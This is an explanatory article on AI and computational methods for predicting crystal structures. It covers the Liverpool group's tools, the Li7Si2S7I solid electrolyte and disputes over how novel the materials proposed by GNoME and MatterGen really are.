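The group's own general-purpose program for structure prediction, FUSE (Flexible Unit Structure Engine), is another heuristic search. It assembles trial crystals from small blocks of atoms. Antypov and colleagues describe a newer version that begins with a generative model, an AI model that proposes crystal structures after training on known ones. FUSE starts its search from the model's suggestions for how atoms might be arranged around one another.

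The two parts of the method have different weaknesses. A generative model, such as Microsoft's MatterGen, is quick and tends to produce chemically sensible arrangements, but it relies on patterns in known crystals and doesn't search for the lowest-energy structure for a given composition. A search guided by computed energies can move well away from known crystals, but it wastes much of its time if it starts in a poor region. Starting the search from the model's suggestions should save time without limiting it to what the model has learned.

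Generative models may soon reduce the need for search. *Data-Driven Crystal Structure Prediction for Ternary Metal Chalcogenides* compares three ways to predict the structures of compounds of three elements, one of them sulfur or a close relative. The simplest, substituting new elements into a known structure, took seconds on a workstation. A generative model called Chemeleon produced hundreds of structures in minutes, and these were more varied and more stable than those from substitution or an evolutionary search. If that advantage extends to the four- and five-element materials that interest the Liverpool group, a good search program will be less valuable. Those materials are harder to predict, though, because their atoms can be arranged in many more ways and there are fewer known examples to learn from.

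### Guaranteeing the best structure

None of these searches can show when to stop. If a program has tried a thousand structures and found none on the hull, the composition may be unstable, or the program may have missed a stable structure. *Optimality guarantees for crystal structure prediction* (Gusev, Adamson and colleagues, 2023), a *Nature* paper from Rosseinsky's group and Liverpool computer scientists, offered a way to tell which.

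They divided the repeating unit into a grid of points and asked which atom, if any, should occupy each one. For every point p and every element t there is a variable X(p, t), which equals 1 if an atom of t sits at p and 0 if it does not. The energy of the whole arrangement, counting each pair of atoms once, is then:

E = Σ α(p, t; q, u) × X(p, t) × X(q, u)

Here α(p, t; q, u) is the energy between an atom of t at point p and an atom of u at point q, including their repeats throughout the crystal. It doesn't depend on where the other atoms are, so a computer can work out every value in advance and store them in a table. The task is to choose the Xs that make E as small as possible while obeying two rules:

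- **One atom per point:** for each p, the sum of X(p, t) over all elements is at most 1.
- **Correct composition:** for each t, the sum of X(p, t) over all points equals the required number of atoms of that element.

This kind of problem, with whole-number choices, a quantity to minimise and a set of rules, is called an integer program. Airlines and logistics firms solve similar problems to plan schedules and routes, so powerful software for solving them already exists.

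A toy crystal in one dimension shows how the formula works. Its repeating unit has four points in a row, with point 4 next to point 1 of the following unit, and it must hold one positive and one negative ion. Suppose that ions at neighbouring points are too close and repel each other, with an energy of +1 eV, while ions two points apart attract, with an energy of −3 eV. If the positive ion is at point 1 and the negative ion at point 2, two of the Xs equal 1 and the rest are zero. Every term that contains a zero disappears, which leaves E = +1 eV. Moving the negative ion to point 3 gives E = −3 eV. None of the 12 ways to place the two ions has a lower energy, so this is guaranteed to be the optimum. Four of the 12 have this energy, but they are all the same crystal shifted along, and in real problems such duplicates slow the software down.

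The atoms in a real crystal can be arranged in far too many ways to check one by one. Strontium titanate (SrTiO3) has one strontium, one titanium and three oxygen atoms in its smallest repeating unit, and there are about 152 million ways to place these on a grid of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 points. Gusev and colleagues found the best arrangement in three seconds with a technique called branch and cut.

Branch and cut first solves an easier problem in which the Xs can be fractions, such as 0.3 of a titanium atom. The answer is usually physically meaningless, but it sets a limit because no real arrangement can have lower energy. The software then splits the problem into branches, for example one in which a strontium atom occupies point 42 and one in which it does not, and computes a limit for each. If the best real arrangement so far has an energy of −150 eV and the limit for one branch is −140 eV, nothing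 in that branch can be better, so the software discards it without examining the perhaps millions of arrangements it contains. The "cuts" are extra rules that exclude fractional answers without excluding any real ones. When the limit for the remaining branches reaches the energy of the best arrangement found, the software has proved that no better one exists on the grid.

Finally, the atoms can move off the grid to the nearest energy minimum. For the garnet Ca3Al2Si3O12, which has 160 atoms in its repeating unit, the integer program took one second on a desktop computer. The atoms then moved an average of only 0.29 ångströms to reach the structure known from experiment.

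### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to arrangements on the grid, so the grid must be fine enough for the result to hold for a real crystal. With points about 1 ångström apart and little symmetry imposed, the best arrangement for the mineral spinel, MgAl2O4, settled into the wrong structure. Gusev and colleagues recovered the right one by letting each of the four lowest-energy arrangements settle. In their tests, a spacing of 0.6 to 0.7 ångströms was enough to avoid the problem.

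The energies are also calculated more simply than in DFT. The method treats atoms as charged points that repel one another at short range, with a separate set of repulsion values for each material. This works reasonably well for many oxides but is less suitable for materials in which atoms share electrons. The guarantee is only as reliable as the energies in the table.

The tests also gave the software a lot of help. All five compositions were well-known materials with cubic repeating units, which make up about 21% of the database. The team supplied the size of the unit, rounded from the experimental value, and symmetry taken from the known structure. A chemist looking for an unknown material would have neither. The size seems to matter little, as the software found the same arrangement for SrTiO3 with any unit between 3 and 5 ångströms wide. Symmetry matters much more, as a run on a 135-atom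 unit of SrTiO3 took two seconds with the crystal's full symmetry but nearly two hours with a weaker version.

In *Crystal structure prediction using graph neural combinatorial optimization*, Gerolymatos, Brubaker and colleagues (2026) removed the symmetry altogether. Their team includes Vladimir Gusev, who was first author on the *Nature* paper. They gave the exact method 24 hours to place the 40 atoms of a larger SrTiO3 unit on 512 points, a problem with about 10⁷⁴ possible arrangements. The energy of the best arrangement it found was 7% short of the optimum.

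They also built a neural network as an alternative. It assigns each point a probability of holding each element or staying empty, then adjusts these probabilities to lower the total energy while keeping the composition correct, without training on known crystals. It found the best arrangement for the 40-atom unit, did better than the exact method on spinel and garnet, and was about equal to it on the other large problems. The network can be used on larger problems, but it can't prove that an arrangement is the best, which was the main attraction of the 2023 method.

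Neither approach is accurate enough yet to choose compositions without using symmetry. For spinel, the network's best energy was about 5% short of the known structure's, a gap of 1.3 eV per atom. Chemists use the hull to judge differences of about 0.05 eV. Gerolymatos and colleagues deliberately left out the final step in which atoms settle off the grid, and including it would close part of this gap. They suggest using the network to generate probe structures quickly, which could be a good use for it, but they have not yet tested it across a whole phase field.

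For Matter Machine, the exact method is probably more useful as a check than as an everyday tool. It can show when a search that uses less computing power has missed the best structure, and it can rule out a composition for simple ionic materials with high symmetry. It would not have been enough alone for the 2021 material, Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7, because that material has atoms scattered at random over shared sites, which a method that gives every atom a fixed place can only approximate.

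### Starting from a chemist's rules

The VAE learns from examples, and its ranking comes without reasons a chemist could check. COMGEN, a newer tool from the group, uses explicit rules. The user specifies the conditions a worthwhile composition must meet, and the software finds compositions that meet all of them. It uses automated reasoning, a branch of AI that derives answers by logic, so a chemist can trace any result back to the rules that produced it.

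Antypov and colleagues list some of the rules: the charges must balance, the formula may contain only so many atoms, the ions must have suitable relative sizes, and the compound must be reachable from chosen starting materials. Users can also require a minimum distance from every known compound, which prevents the software from returning trivial variations. The group measures this distance by treating a composition as piles of atoms laid out along an ordering of the elements, and calculating how much would have to move, and how far, to turn one composition into another. Replacing sulfur with selenium is a much shorter move than replacing it with lithium.

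In *Exploration of Chemical Space Through Automated Reasoning*, the group combined COMGEN with its other tools to look for lithium electrolytes. The rules produced 59 compositions. FUSE computed probe structures for them and compared their energies with the hull, and a separate machine-learning model predicted whether each would conduct lithium well. Eight candidates remained, including Li5Al2S4Cl3 and Li2Al2S3Cl2, which both obey the first rule. In Li5Al2S4Cl3, for example, five lithium ions and two aluminium ions carry a charge of 5 + 6 = +11, while four sulfur ions and three chlorine ions carry −8 − 3 = −11.

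This workflow fixes one weakness of the 2021 study by considering conductivity before anyone makes the material. It also suits a company with industrial customers, because their requirements can be written in as rules. A battery maker could, for example, exclude germanium or allow only cheap starting materials. A network trained on past discoveries has no obvious way to include such requirements. However, the software also applies bad rules strictly. If a chemist sets the limit on ion sizes too tightly, the software removes a good material from the list and nobody notices.

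There is also less evidence for COMGEN than for the VAE. Its eight compounds are predictions from a probe structure and a conductivity model, either of which could be wrong. The VAE ranking has at least led chemists to a material they could make and measure.

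## What materials has the method produced?

The most important material from Rosseinsky's group so far is Li7Si2S7I, a solid electrolyte that Han, Vasylenko and colleagues described in *Superionic lithium transport via multiple coordination environments defined by two-anion packing* (2024). It conducts lithium about as well as the liquid electrolyte in today's batteries, and far better than Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7, the group's 2021 material. The group has also made several oxides with new structures, including one that conducts heat unusually poorly.

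### A conductor modelled on metals

The idea behind Li7Si2S7I came from chemists. In a solid lithium conductor, large negative ions pack together like balls, and the small lithium ions move through the gaps. Atoms in a pure metal also pack this way, usually in one of a few simple arrangements. Intermetallics, compounds of two or more metals, have many more arrangements. Some also absorb hydrogen, which moves quickly through the gaps between the metal atoms.

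Antypov and colleagues explain that three families of fast lithium conductors already had negative ions arranged in patterns related to intermetallics: the argyrodites, Li10GeP2S12 and an oxide of lithium, lanthanum and zirconium. The group proposed to build such a pattern on purpose, with two kinds of negative ion in place of the two metals and lithium in the gaps, where the hydrogen goes. A fourth element would bond firmly to the negative ions and hold the framework together while the lithium moved.

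The VAE ranked lithium, silicon, sulfur and chlorine first, but the chemists chose the ninth-ranked set, which has iodine instead of chlorine. The design needed the two negative ions to occupy separate positions. Sulfur and chlorine ions have radii of about 1.84 and 1.81 ångströms, so they easily swap places, as they had in the 2021 material. An iodine ion has a radius of about 2.20 ångströms, so it is much less likely to occupy a sulfur position.

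Later experiments suggest the chemists were right to overrule the ranking. *Superionic Lithium Mobility in Low Symmetry Li7Si2S7I Polymorph Accessed via Si2S7 Dimer* (Han, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to replace the iodine in Li7Si2S7I with chlorine. The original structure accepted only a little chlorine, and the samples became less pure as the chlorine content rose. The top-ranked set may contain another useful material, but it probably would not have led to this structure.

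Calculations of probe structures then picked out a promising range of proportions. The chemists heated several of the candidates in carbon crucibles, and X-ray diffraction revealed an unknown material, according to *Solid Electrolytes*, a news article about the synchrotron work. They grew crystals of it in molten sulfur and worked out the structure at Diamond Light Source, a synchrotron in Oxfordshire. With the formula settled, they could make a pure powder:

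3 Li2S + LiI + 2 SiS2 → Li7Si2S7I

The result largely supported the hypothesis. Sulfur and iodine form the same network as the atoms in NiZr, an intermetallic of nickel and zirconium, but they divide the network's positions differently than the two metals do.

Rosseinsky said that "the final decisions were always made by the researchers and not the software", as Dumé reported in *Solid-state battery electrolyte makes a fast lithium-ion conductor* (2024). That fits the published account, in which the chemists supplied the design and chose the elements, the VAE gave them some assurance that those elements would form a compound, and the energy calculations indicated roughly which proportions to try.

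### Why 0.01 S/cm matters

Li7Si2S7I has a conductivity of 0.0101 S/cm at room temperature, just above the 0.01 S/cm threshold for solid-state batteries. Liquid electrolytes have conductivities in the same range.

A rough calculation shows how an electrolyte's conductivity affects the voltage needed to drive current through it. The resistance of one square centimetre of electrolyte is its thickness divided by its conductivity. For a layer of Li7Si2S7I 50 micrometres (0.005 cm) thick, that is about 0.5 ohms. Charging a car battery in an hour requires around 3 milliamps per square centimetre (mA/cm²), and driving that current through the layer takes only 0.0015 volts. The same layer of Li3.3SnS3.3Cl0.7 would need more than 6 volts, more than a lithium cell produces.

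By this calculation, even 0.001 S/cm would be enough, because the loss would be only 0.015 volts. The threshold is higher because a solid-state battery also needs electrolyte inside its positive electrode, mixed with the particles that store the lithium. Ions have to wind between those particles, which makes the effective conductivity there much lower, and the electrode may also be thicker than the separating layer.

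Li7Si2S7I also changed ideas about how ions move through solids. An ion travels by hopping from one site to the next, and each hop has an energy barrier. If ions are much more stable in some sites than in others, they tend to get stuck there. Chemists had therefore looked for structures in which all the lithium sites are alike, with similar neighbours at similar distances. Most of the best conductors seemed to have such structures.

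Lithium ions can move easily through Li7Si2S7I despite its irregular structure. The crystal has 15 distinct kinds of lithium site, and simulations identified 162 different hops between them. The sites differ in shape and in their mix of sulfur and iodine neighbours, but the barriers between them are all low, so an ion has many other routes if one is blocked. Chemists can therefore consider many irregular structures that they would previously have ruled out, which may prove more valuable than the material itself.

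### Adding germanium or chlorine

Li7Si2S7I conducts less well at low temperatures because its lithium ions settle into fewer of the available sites. In *Enhancement of Low Temperature Superionic Conductivity by Suppression of Li Site Ordering*, Han, Daniels and colleagues (2024) countered this by replacing some of the silicon with germanium, a larger atom from the same column of the periodic table. The larger atoms stretch the framework and create a sixteenth lithium site. All 16 sites stay in use down to 30 kelvin (−243°C), and the lithium remains highly mobile down to about −73°C.

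Replacing silicon with germanium makes almost no difference to conductivity at 30°C. A sample with 60% of its silicon replaced, slightly above the 55% limit in the group's later review, had a conductivity of 0.0102 S/cm. Germanium helps only at low temperatures, where the new version is comparable with the best lithium conductors. That could matter for a car in winter or for equipment in space.

In June 2026 the group reported the newest member of the family, Li7Si2S7I0.89Cl0.11, which came out of the attempt to add chlorine. The chemists grew crystals in a molten mixture of lithium chloride and lithium iodide, and some had a structure they had not seen before. Sulfur and iodine are packed as in the original, with a little chlorine in the iodine positions, but the pairs of silicon atoms all point the same way instead of alternating.

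Nobody has measured how well the new material conducts, because the group could not make a pure powder of it. They tried many compositions and temperatures, but the original structure kept forming instead. The group therefore simulated the movement of the atoms at 127 to 227°C and extrapolated to room temperature, which gave a conductivity of 0.019 S/cm. The same kind of simulation gives 0.023 S/cm for Li7Si2S7I, more than twice the measured value, although the uncertainty is large. The real figure for the new material may therefore be closer to 0.01 S/cm.

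Even so, the finding supports the original design. The silicon moved and the crystal's symmetry changed, but the simulated conductivity stayed about the same, which suggests that the packing of the negative ions matters most. The computer only ran the simulation, since the structure itself was an unexpected result of growing crystals.

### New oxides

The group was using probe structures by 2017, when Collins, Dyer and colleagues reported the two oxides of yttrium, strontium, calcium and gallium in *Accelerated discovery of two crystal structure types in a complex inorganic phase field*. Neither oxide had the computed structure, and their actual structures were far too complicated for a calculation to have found.

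One of the materials is related to perovskite, but its repeating unit is 64 times as large and has 102 atomic sites, according to ISIS Neutron and Muon Source's *A computer-generated roadmap to new materials*. The chemists needed neutron, X-ray and electron diffraction to determine its structure. Even then, they could not tell the yttrium and strontium ions apart by diffraction, because the two have the same number of electrons.

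Ba10Y6Ti4O27, an oxide of barium, yttrium and titanium, is a better test of the method because the group was looking for a particular property, low thermal conductivity (Collins, Daniels and colleagues, 2021, *Discovery of a Low Thermal Conductivity Oxide Guided by Probe Structure Prediction*). Materials that conduct heat poorly are useful in protective coatings for hot machinery and in thermoelectrics, which turn waste heat into electricity.

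The researchers first mapped the energies of two phase fields. The strontium field had no promising unexplored regions, while the barium field had two. To choose between them, the researchers trained machine-learning models on known materials to predict thermal conductivity from composition alone. The predictions averaged 7 watts per metre per kelvin in one region and 16 in the other, so they chose the region with the lower average. Its three corners were 42, 61 and 62 meV per atom above the hull. The most stable untried composition on the map, at 19 meV per atom, lay outside this region, so a search based on stability alone would probably have started elsewhere.

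The chemists made two compositions in the chosen region under a range of conditions, and both gave X-ray peaks that matched nothing on record. They used an electron microscope to estimate the composition of individual particles, then made another 30 compositions to isolate the new material. Because it is metastable, they also had to find the right heating time, temperature and cooling rate.

The arrangement of atoms in an ordinary crystal repeats at regular intervals. In Ba10Y6Ti4O27, the arrangement of metal atoms almost repeats every four units along one direction, but the true interval is about 4.006 units. The pattern shifts gradually relative to the underlying crystal and never lines up with it exactly. Heat travels through a solid like this mostly as atomic vibrations, which the irregular pattern confines.

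The group has described this material more boldly over time. In 2021 Collins and colleagues wrote that its thermal conductivity "equals the lowest reported for an oxide" and that it "can be considered as a quasicrystal", a solid whose ordered structure never exactly repeats. Four years later, Antypov and colleagues dropped both qualifications, calling the conductivity a record low and the material the first bulk oxide quasicrystal. The earlier wording is safer, because the material lacks the unusual rotational symmetries that made quasicrystals famous and counts as one only under a broader mathematical definition.

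It is also some way from being useful. Collins and colleagues call it a "lead material", meaning a starting point for chemists to improve. In a turbine blade coating, it would stay hot for thousands of hours and could break down because it is metastable. To work as a thermoelectric, it would also have to conduct electricity.

### Could chemists have found these materials anyway?

As with the 2021 material, none of these papers compares the method with chemists working without it. Antypov and colleagues accept that nobody can claim a discovery was possible in only one way. The group has also not published how many phase fields it explored and abandoned, so outsiders cannot calculate its success rate.

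The group's own chemists can find new materials with less help. In *Navigation through high-dimensional chemical space*, Gulay, Zanella and colleagues (2024) reported two new compounds of barium, yttrium, silicon and oxygen from a well-studied phase field. They found the first through electron microscopy and diffraction, and the second with an algorithm that chose each new composition to try.

Ba10Y6Ti4O27 is the best evidence that computation helps. Other researchers had explored its phase field thoroughly and found only one compound containing all four elements, so a chemist who read their work would have had little reason to search it again. Antypov and colleagues say the calculations gave the team the confidence to try a wider range of conditions. This is believable, but the calculations' contribution is hard to measure because persistence and good technique may have mattered just as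 much.

### From laboratory material to product

Nearly all lithium batteries on sale still use a liquid electrolyte, and companies developing solid ones rarely disclose their exact recipes. So the fairest comparison for Li7Si2S7I is with the argyrodites and Li10GeP2S12, which are also sulfides and are well studied. *New Family of Argyrodite Thioantimonate Lithium Superionic Conductors* (2019) reports an argyrodite containing silicon and antimony with a conductivity of 0.024 S/cm.

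| Electrolyte | Conductivity near room temperature (S/cm) | Germanium by weight | Iodine by weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li7Si2S7I | 0.0101 | None | 28% |
| Li7Si0.8Ge1.2S7I | 0.0102 | 17% | 25% |
| Li10GeP2S12 | Above 0.01 | 12% | None |
| Li6.6Si0.6Sb0.4S5I (argyrodite) | Up to 0.024 | None | 32% |

Li7Si2S7I is good enough to be interesting, but it isn't the best. It is a first attempt and has been public only since 2024, whereas chemists described the lithium argyrodites in 2008 and spent more than a decade improving them.

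Conductivity also depends on how a manufacturer forms the electrolyte into a layer. The 0.024 S/cm figure is for an argyrodite pellet that was sintered, or heated until its grains fused. Pressing the powder without heating it gave 0.0148 S/cm. The Liverpool group also sintered its pellets, to 96% of the maximum possible density. If cold pressing reduced Li7Si2S7I's conductivity by the same proportion, it would drop to about 0.006 S/cm. Battery makers would prefer to avoid sintering, because heating an electrolyte against an electrode can make the two react.

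They can react even without heat. An electrolyte is stable only within a certain range of voltages. Lithium metal, which many developers want as the negative electrode, is at 0 volts by definition, and common positive electrodes are at around 4 volts. Argyrodites are stable only between 1.71 and 2.01 volts, as Tang notes in *Stabilizing Lithium Metal Surface in Solid‐State Batteries via Single‐Step Gas‐Phase* (2026), so they break down at both electrodes. Tang addresses this by putting a thin layer of lithium nitride between the electrolyte and the lithium. Li7Si2S7I is a similar sulfide and may well need protective layers too, which would add cost and a manufacturing step.

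The Liverpool group tested Li7Si2S7I in a working battery, but only at a low current. The *Readme file for data relating to Superionic lithium transport via multiple coordination* gives a charging current of 5 milliamps per gram of lithium cobalt oxide, the material in the positive electrode. At that rate a full charge takes about 30 hours. Per square centimetre, the current is roughly a hundredth of what a car would need to charge in an hour. In a separate test, the group passed lithium back and forth between two lithium electrodes at up to 0.1 mA/cm², about a thirtieth of what the car would need. Academic groups often start with low currents, so these tests don't show that the material would fail at higher ones. But a battery maker would want to see hundreds of fast charges before seriously considering it.

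Air is another problem for sulfides, many of which react with moisture and give off hydrogen sulfide, a poisonous gas. Factories can work in dry rooms, but this adds cost. The Liverpool chemists made their own lithium sulfide and silicon sulfide to keep oxygen out, and heated the mixture in a sealed tube under vacuum. Some sulfides tolerate air. Oyekunle, Truong and colleagues (2025) reported one, Li3.6In7S11.8Cl, but about two-thirds of its weight is indium, a scarce metal.

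Cost is one of the stronger points of Li7Si2S7I. The University of Liverpool's *Li ion conductor discovery unlocks new direction for sustainable batteries* describes its elements as non-toxic and abundant. This is true of silicon and sulfur, but iodine is rare in the Earth's crust, although producers can extract it from concentrated deposits and brines. The germanium version is harder to justify on cost. *Research Progress on Solid-State Electrolytes in Solid-State Lithium Batteries* (2024) says that germanium's scarcity and price limit the use of Li10GeP2S12, and Liverpool's germanium version contains an even larger share of the element. A manufacturer would probably pay for it only where performance in the cold matters more than price.

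Finally, somebody would have to make the material in bulk. The published recipe starts with less than a gram of powder, which a chemist grinds by hand for 20 minutes, heats at 450°C for two days, grinds again and heats for another two days. A battery factory would need tonnes of the material, with the same purity in every batch, and a large supply of pure silicon sulfide, which the Liverpool chemists had to make themselves.

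## Does AI find new crystal structures or variants of known ones?

Most of the crystals that AI has proposed so far are variants of known ones. Rosseinsky's group at Liverpool starts from a hypothesis, picks one set of elements and computes a few hundred compositions at most. Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which built the two best-known rival systems, search most of the periodic table and produce millions of candidates. The Liverpool group argues that these totals greatly overstate how much is new. Outside tests mostly support that argument, but they also show that chemists have usually made variants too.

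### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

Google DeepMind published GNoME (Graph Networks for Materials Exploration) in November 2023. Its core is a graph network, a neural network that treats atoms as points linked to their neighbours and predicts the energy of the whole arrangement. The network can filter out poor candidates with far less computing than DFT needs.

Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, trained the first version of their network on about 69,000 materials from the Materials Project. They made new candidates by swapping elements in known crystals, kept those the network predicted to be stable, computed their energies with DFT and added the results to the training data. Over six rounds, they generated more than a billion candidates. At first, fewer than 6% of the candidates checked with DFT were stable, but by the end more than 80%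 were. A second method started from a formula alone and tried 100 random arrangements of its atoms. Its success rate rose from under 3% to 33%.

The search found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in the existing databases. Some of these displaced many of the others from the hull, as the imaginary compound A2B displaced A3B. The remaining 381,000 raised the number of crystals predicted to be stable from 48,000 to 421,000.

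The laboratory evidence was indirect and came from chemists elsewhere, who had independently made 736 of the structures. The team had also started from the March 2021 versions of the databases, so it could check GNoME against later additions. Of 3,182 compositions that the Materials Project had added since, GNoME's database contained 2,202, and 91% of those had the matching structure. GNoME did well at predicting other people's results, but some of these matches are between two calculations, because the Materials Project also lists crystals that nobody has made.

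In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri took ten random entries from GNoME's database of stable structures and traced all ten to known structures. The sample is small, so even if a quarter of the entries had new structures, a draw of ten would miss them all about 6% of the time. But the result does suggest that most entries are variants of known structures.

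Cheetham and Seshadri also found many entries of little practical use. About 11% contain highly radioactive elements such as actinium, which is so scarce that a tonne of uranium yields less than a milligram. One entry, TbSmF30, has 30 fluorine atoms for every two metal atoms, which breaks the usual rules of chemical bonding. They concluded that there was "scant evidence" of compounds that were novel, credible and useful all at once, though they welcomed the idea of a larger catalogue.

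Researchers have since tried to identify the entries that chemists could make. In *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model on crystals that chemists had made and applied it to 554,054 GNoME candidates. The model classified 92,310 (17%) as likely to be makeable. They also listed 17 GNoME candidates that match crystals made in the laboratory, of which the model classified only 11 as likely to be makeable. The filter therefore shortens the list but probably discards many materials that could be made.

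### How one material becomes hundreds of structures

Much of the dispute over numbers arises from disorder. Zirconium and hafnium are so alike that they usually share the same sites in a crystal at random. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite element at every site, so it can't represent this disorder directly and has to put the two metals in some repeating pattern.

Suppose a row of sites is half zirconium and half hafnium. If the pattern repeats every four sites, the metals can alternate either singly or in pairs. There are eight possible patterns for eight sites and 440 for 16, if shifted and mirrored copies count as the same. A database can list each pattern as a separate crystal, and many may have almost the same energy.

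In a furnace, heat favours the random arrangement. For two metals in equal amounts, random mixing lowers the free energy (the quantity that decides which arrangement wins at a given temperature) by this much per site:

kT ln 2

Here T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 0.086 meV per kelvin. At 1,000 kelvin the result is 60 meV. Arranging two metals this similar in a pattern lowers the energy by much less than that, so the chemist gets the same disordered material whichever of the 440 patterns the computer proposed.

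Cheetham and Seshadri found many such cases in GNoME's database. One entry, TbSmSeO2, gives terbium and samarium separate sites, although their ions have the same charge and differ in radius by only 0.04 ångströms. If the two metals mix, the crystal has the known structure of La2SeO2.

The symmetry evidence covers the whole database, so it is stronger than the sample of ten. Putting similar atoms in a fixed pattern usually lowers a crystal's symmetry. The two most common symmetry types among experimental crystals account for about 16% of those crystals but only about 2% of GNoME's entries.

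Disorder also affects the claim that GNoME found new structures. Merchant and colleagues counted 45,500 new prototypes, which are structures described without naming their elements, compared with 8,000 in the Materials Project. They wrote that complete swaps of one element for another could not have produced these. That may be true, but GNoME also made partial swaps, replacing only some of an element's atoms. The software that counted the prototypes sorts crystals by their symmetry and the kinds of site their atoms occupy. Splitting one site shared by different elements into two ordered sites changes both, so a single disordered material can produce many "new" prototypes.

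Antypov and colleagues make this criticism from experience. The Liverpool group once calculated which metals could replace some of the iron in YBa2Fe3O8, and had to use artificially ordered models. They correctly identified metals that would fit, then estimated that these would mix at random at the furnace temperature. The real material was indeed disordered, so the chemists had a new composition but no new structure.

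Their most striking example is a 2024 search by Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, which began with 32,598,079 candidates and led to NaxLi3−xYCl6. This material is a solid solution between Li3YCl6 and Na3YCl6, which chemists had already described in the 1990s. Like the germanium version of Li7Si2S7I, it has no natural set of distinct compositions to count.

But the material may still be useful. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (Recatala-Gomez, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes these solid electrolytes as having improved ion transport. A battery developer would care more about that than about how many candidates the search began with or whether the structure was new.

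Deciding what should replace the counts is harder. Antypov and colleagues compared 8,984 known structure types using a continuous measure of the distance between structures. Crystals of the same type differed from one another about as much as crystals of different types did, so no simple cut-off separates new structures from old ones. The researchers want experts to judge novelty, and only after somebody has made the material. That works for a handful of discoveries a year but not for a list of 381,000, and it gives the final say to people with the same training as the critics.

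### MatterGen and its oxide

Microsoft's MatterGen, which appeared in *Nature* in January 2025, proposes crystals directly instead of filtering a list. It is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. During training, the software scrambles known crystals in small steps by moving the atoms, distorting the repeating unit and hiding which element is where. A neural network learns to reverse these steps. To make a new crystal, the network starts from a random arrangement and refines it step by step.

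In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) trained MatterGen on 607,683 computed structures with up to 20 atoms in the repeating unit. They then added small adjustable parts to the network so that a user could ask for certain elements, a type of symmetry or a property such as magnetism. This feature, which GNoME lacks, is MatterGen's main attraction for a company with a particular product in mind.

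In DFT calculations on 1,024 structures generated by MatterGen, 75% were within 100 meV per atom of the convex hull, but only 3% were below it. About 61% matched nothing in a reference set of nearly a million structures. MatterGen also reproduced more than 2,000 experimentally verified crystals that were not in its training data, which is better evidence that it can propose materials chemists can make.

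Zeni and colleagues also compared MatterGen with simple substitution in 27 sets of elements. In sets of three or four elements, substitution was at least as good at finding structures on the hull. MatterGen did better with five. It used 10,240 samples, compared with about 70,000 for substitution and 600,000 for a random search. The Liverpool group often works with four or five elements, so this result is the most relevant to a rival like Matter Machine.

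For a laboratory test, the team asked for materials that strongly resist compression. They tried to make four candidates and reported making one, TaCr2O6. In the computed crystal, tantalum and chromium had separate sites, but in the sample they were mixed at random. The sample's resistance to compression was 169 gigapascals (GPa), within 20% of the target.

The sample has the structure of rutile, a common titanium oxide mineral. Antypov and colleagues point out that it passed a software test for a new composition but failed one for a new framework. The novelty check that Zeni and colleagues used included disordered crystals, but the closest known compound contains equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while the target had twice as much chromium as tantalum.

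Juelsholt (2026) goes further in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, arguing that the team had essentially made that known compound, which chemists first reported in 1971. The compound is in the reference data for MatterGen's novelty check, and three ordered versions of it are in the training data. Juelsholt re-analysed Microsoft's X-ray data and found 43% tantalum and 57% chromium, which is closer to the known compound than to the intended one-third tantalum and two-thirds chromium. The sample also seemed to contain 10% chromium oxide as an impurity, whereas Microsoft had reported 2%.

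The two analyses differ because Microsoft's fit assumed that the atoms did not vibrate, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. Juelsholt is probably right about this, but the new fit required a correction for an instrument that Microsoft had not described, and Juelsholt accepts that the composition it gave could also be wrong. A new measurement would settle which composition is correct. The known compound also resists compression slightly better, at 181 GPa.

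Researchers disagree over what to call the result. In the same month as Juelsholt's paper, Recatala-Gomez and colleagues described the oxide as the first new material discovered with generative AI. That description is defensible only if a new point in a known solid solution counts as a new material. Juelsholt also looked through MatterGen's other published predictions and, apart from some iron oxides, could not identify any as known compounds.

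### Do newer models go further?

Newer models score higher on the standard test, which counts structures that are close to the hull, different from one another and absent from the training data. Chemeleon2, which was trained with rewards for novel crystals, scored 61.3% against 41.0% for MatterGen in *Guiding Generative Models to Uncover Diverse and Novel Crystals via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). But the test counts a known structure with new elements as novel.

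Negishi and Walsh (2026) designed a stricter test in *Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials*. They trained five models on the same data, generated 10,000 crystals with each and discarded those that were chemically implausible or more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. They first looked for exact copies of training crystals. For each remaining crystal, they took the most similar training crystals, swapped in the generated crystal's elements, let the atoms settle and checked whether the result matched the generated crystal.

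| Source of crystals | Copies | Reachable by swapping elements | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatterGen | 20.5% | 60.6% | 18.9% |
| WyckoffTransformer | 26.6% | 59.7% | 13.7% |
| Chemeleon2 | 8.3% | 80.3% | 11.4% |
| Crystalite | 29.6% | 60.5% | 9.9% |
| DiffCSP++ | 28.7% | 63.0% | 8.3% |
| Database crystals kept out of training | 5.4% | 88.4% | 6.2% |

Between 81% and 92% of the models' plausible crystals were copies or substitutions. Crystalite led a public ranking of such models in June 2026, but fewer than one in ten of its crystals were neither. Training with rewards seems to have led Chemeleon2 to generate substitutions in place of copies, which improves its standard score without producing more new structures.

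The last row of the table weakens the case against AI, however. About 94% of the database crystals left out of the models' training data were also copies or substitutions, a slightly higher share than for any of the five models. Chemists and computational researchers have built these databases largely by changing the elements in known structures, so a model trained on them will do the same.

The new structures were also mostly among the less symmetrical crystals, where MatterGen had many examples to combine. None of its cubic crystals, which are among the most symmetrical, was new by this test, although the training data covered less than 5% of the possible cubic arrangements. Even the less symmetrical crystals classed as "neither" were not always original. One was a training crystal with a nickel atom removed, and another was two training crystals stacked together. An evolutionary program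 such as XtalOpt, which the Liverpool group used in 2021, could probably make both.

Disorder may be easier to fix. Recatala-Gomez and colleagues say that current generative models are limited to perfect crystals, but they also describe Dis-GEN, a newer model that can generate crystals in which elements share a site. It was trained on the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which records disorder, instead of on DFT calculations, which have to remove it. Such a model could propose a solid solution as one material, which would answer much of the criticism about counting.

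### The GdNiSn4 test

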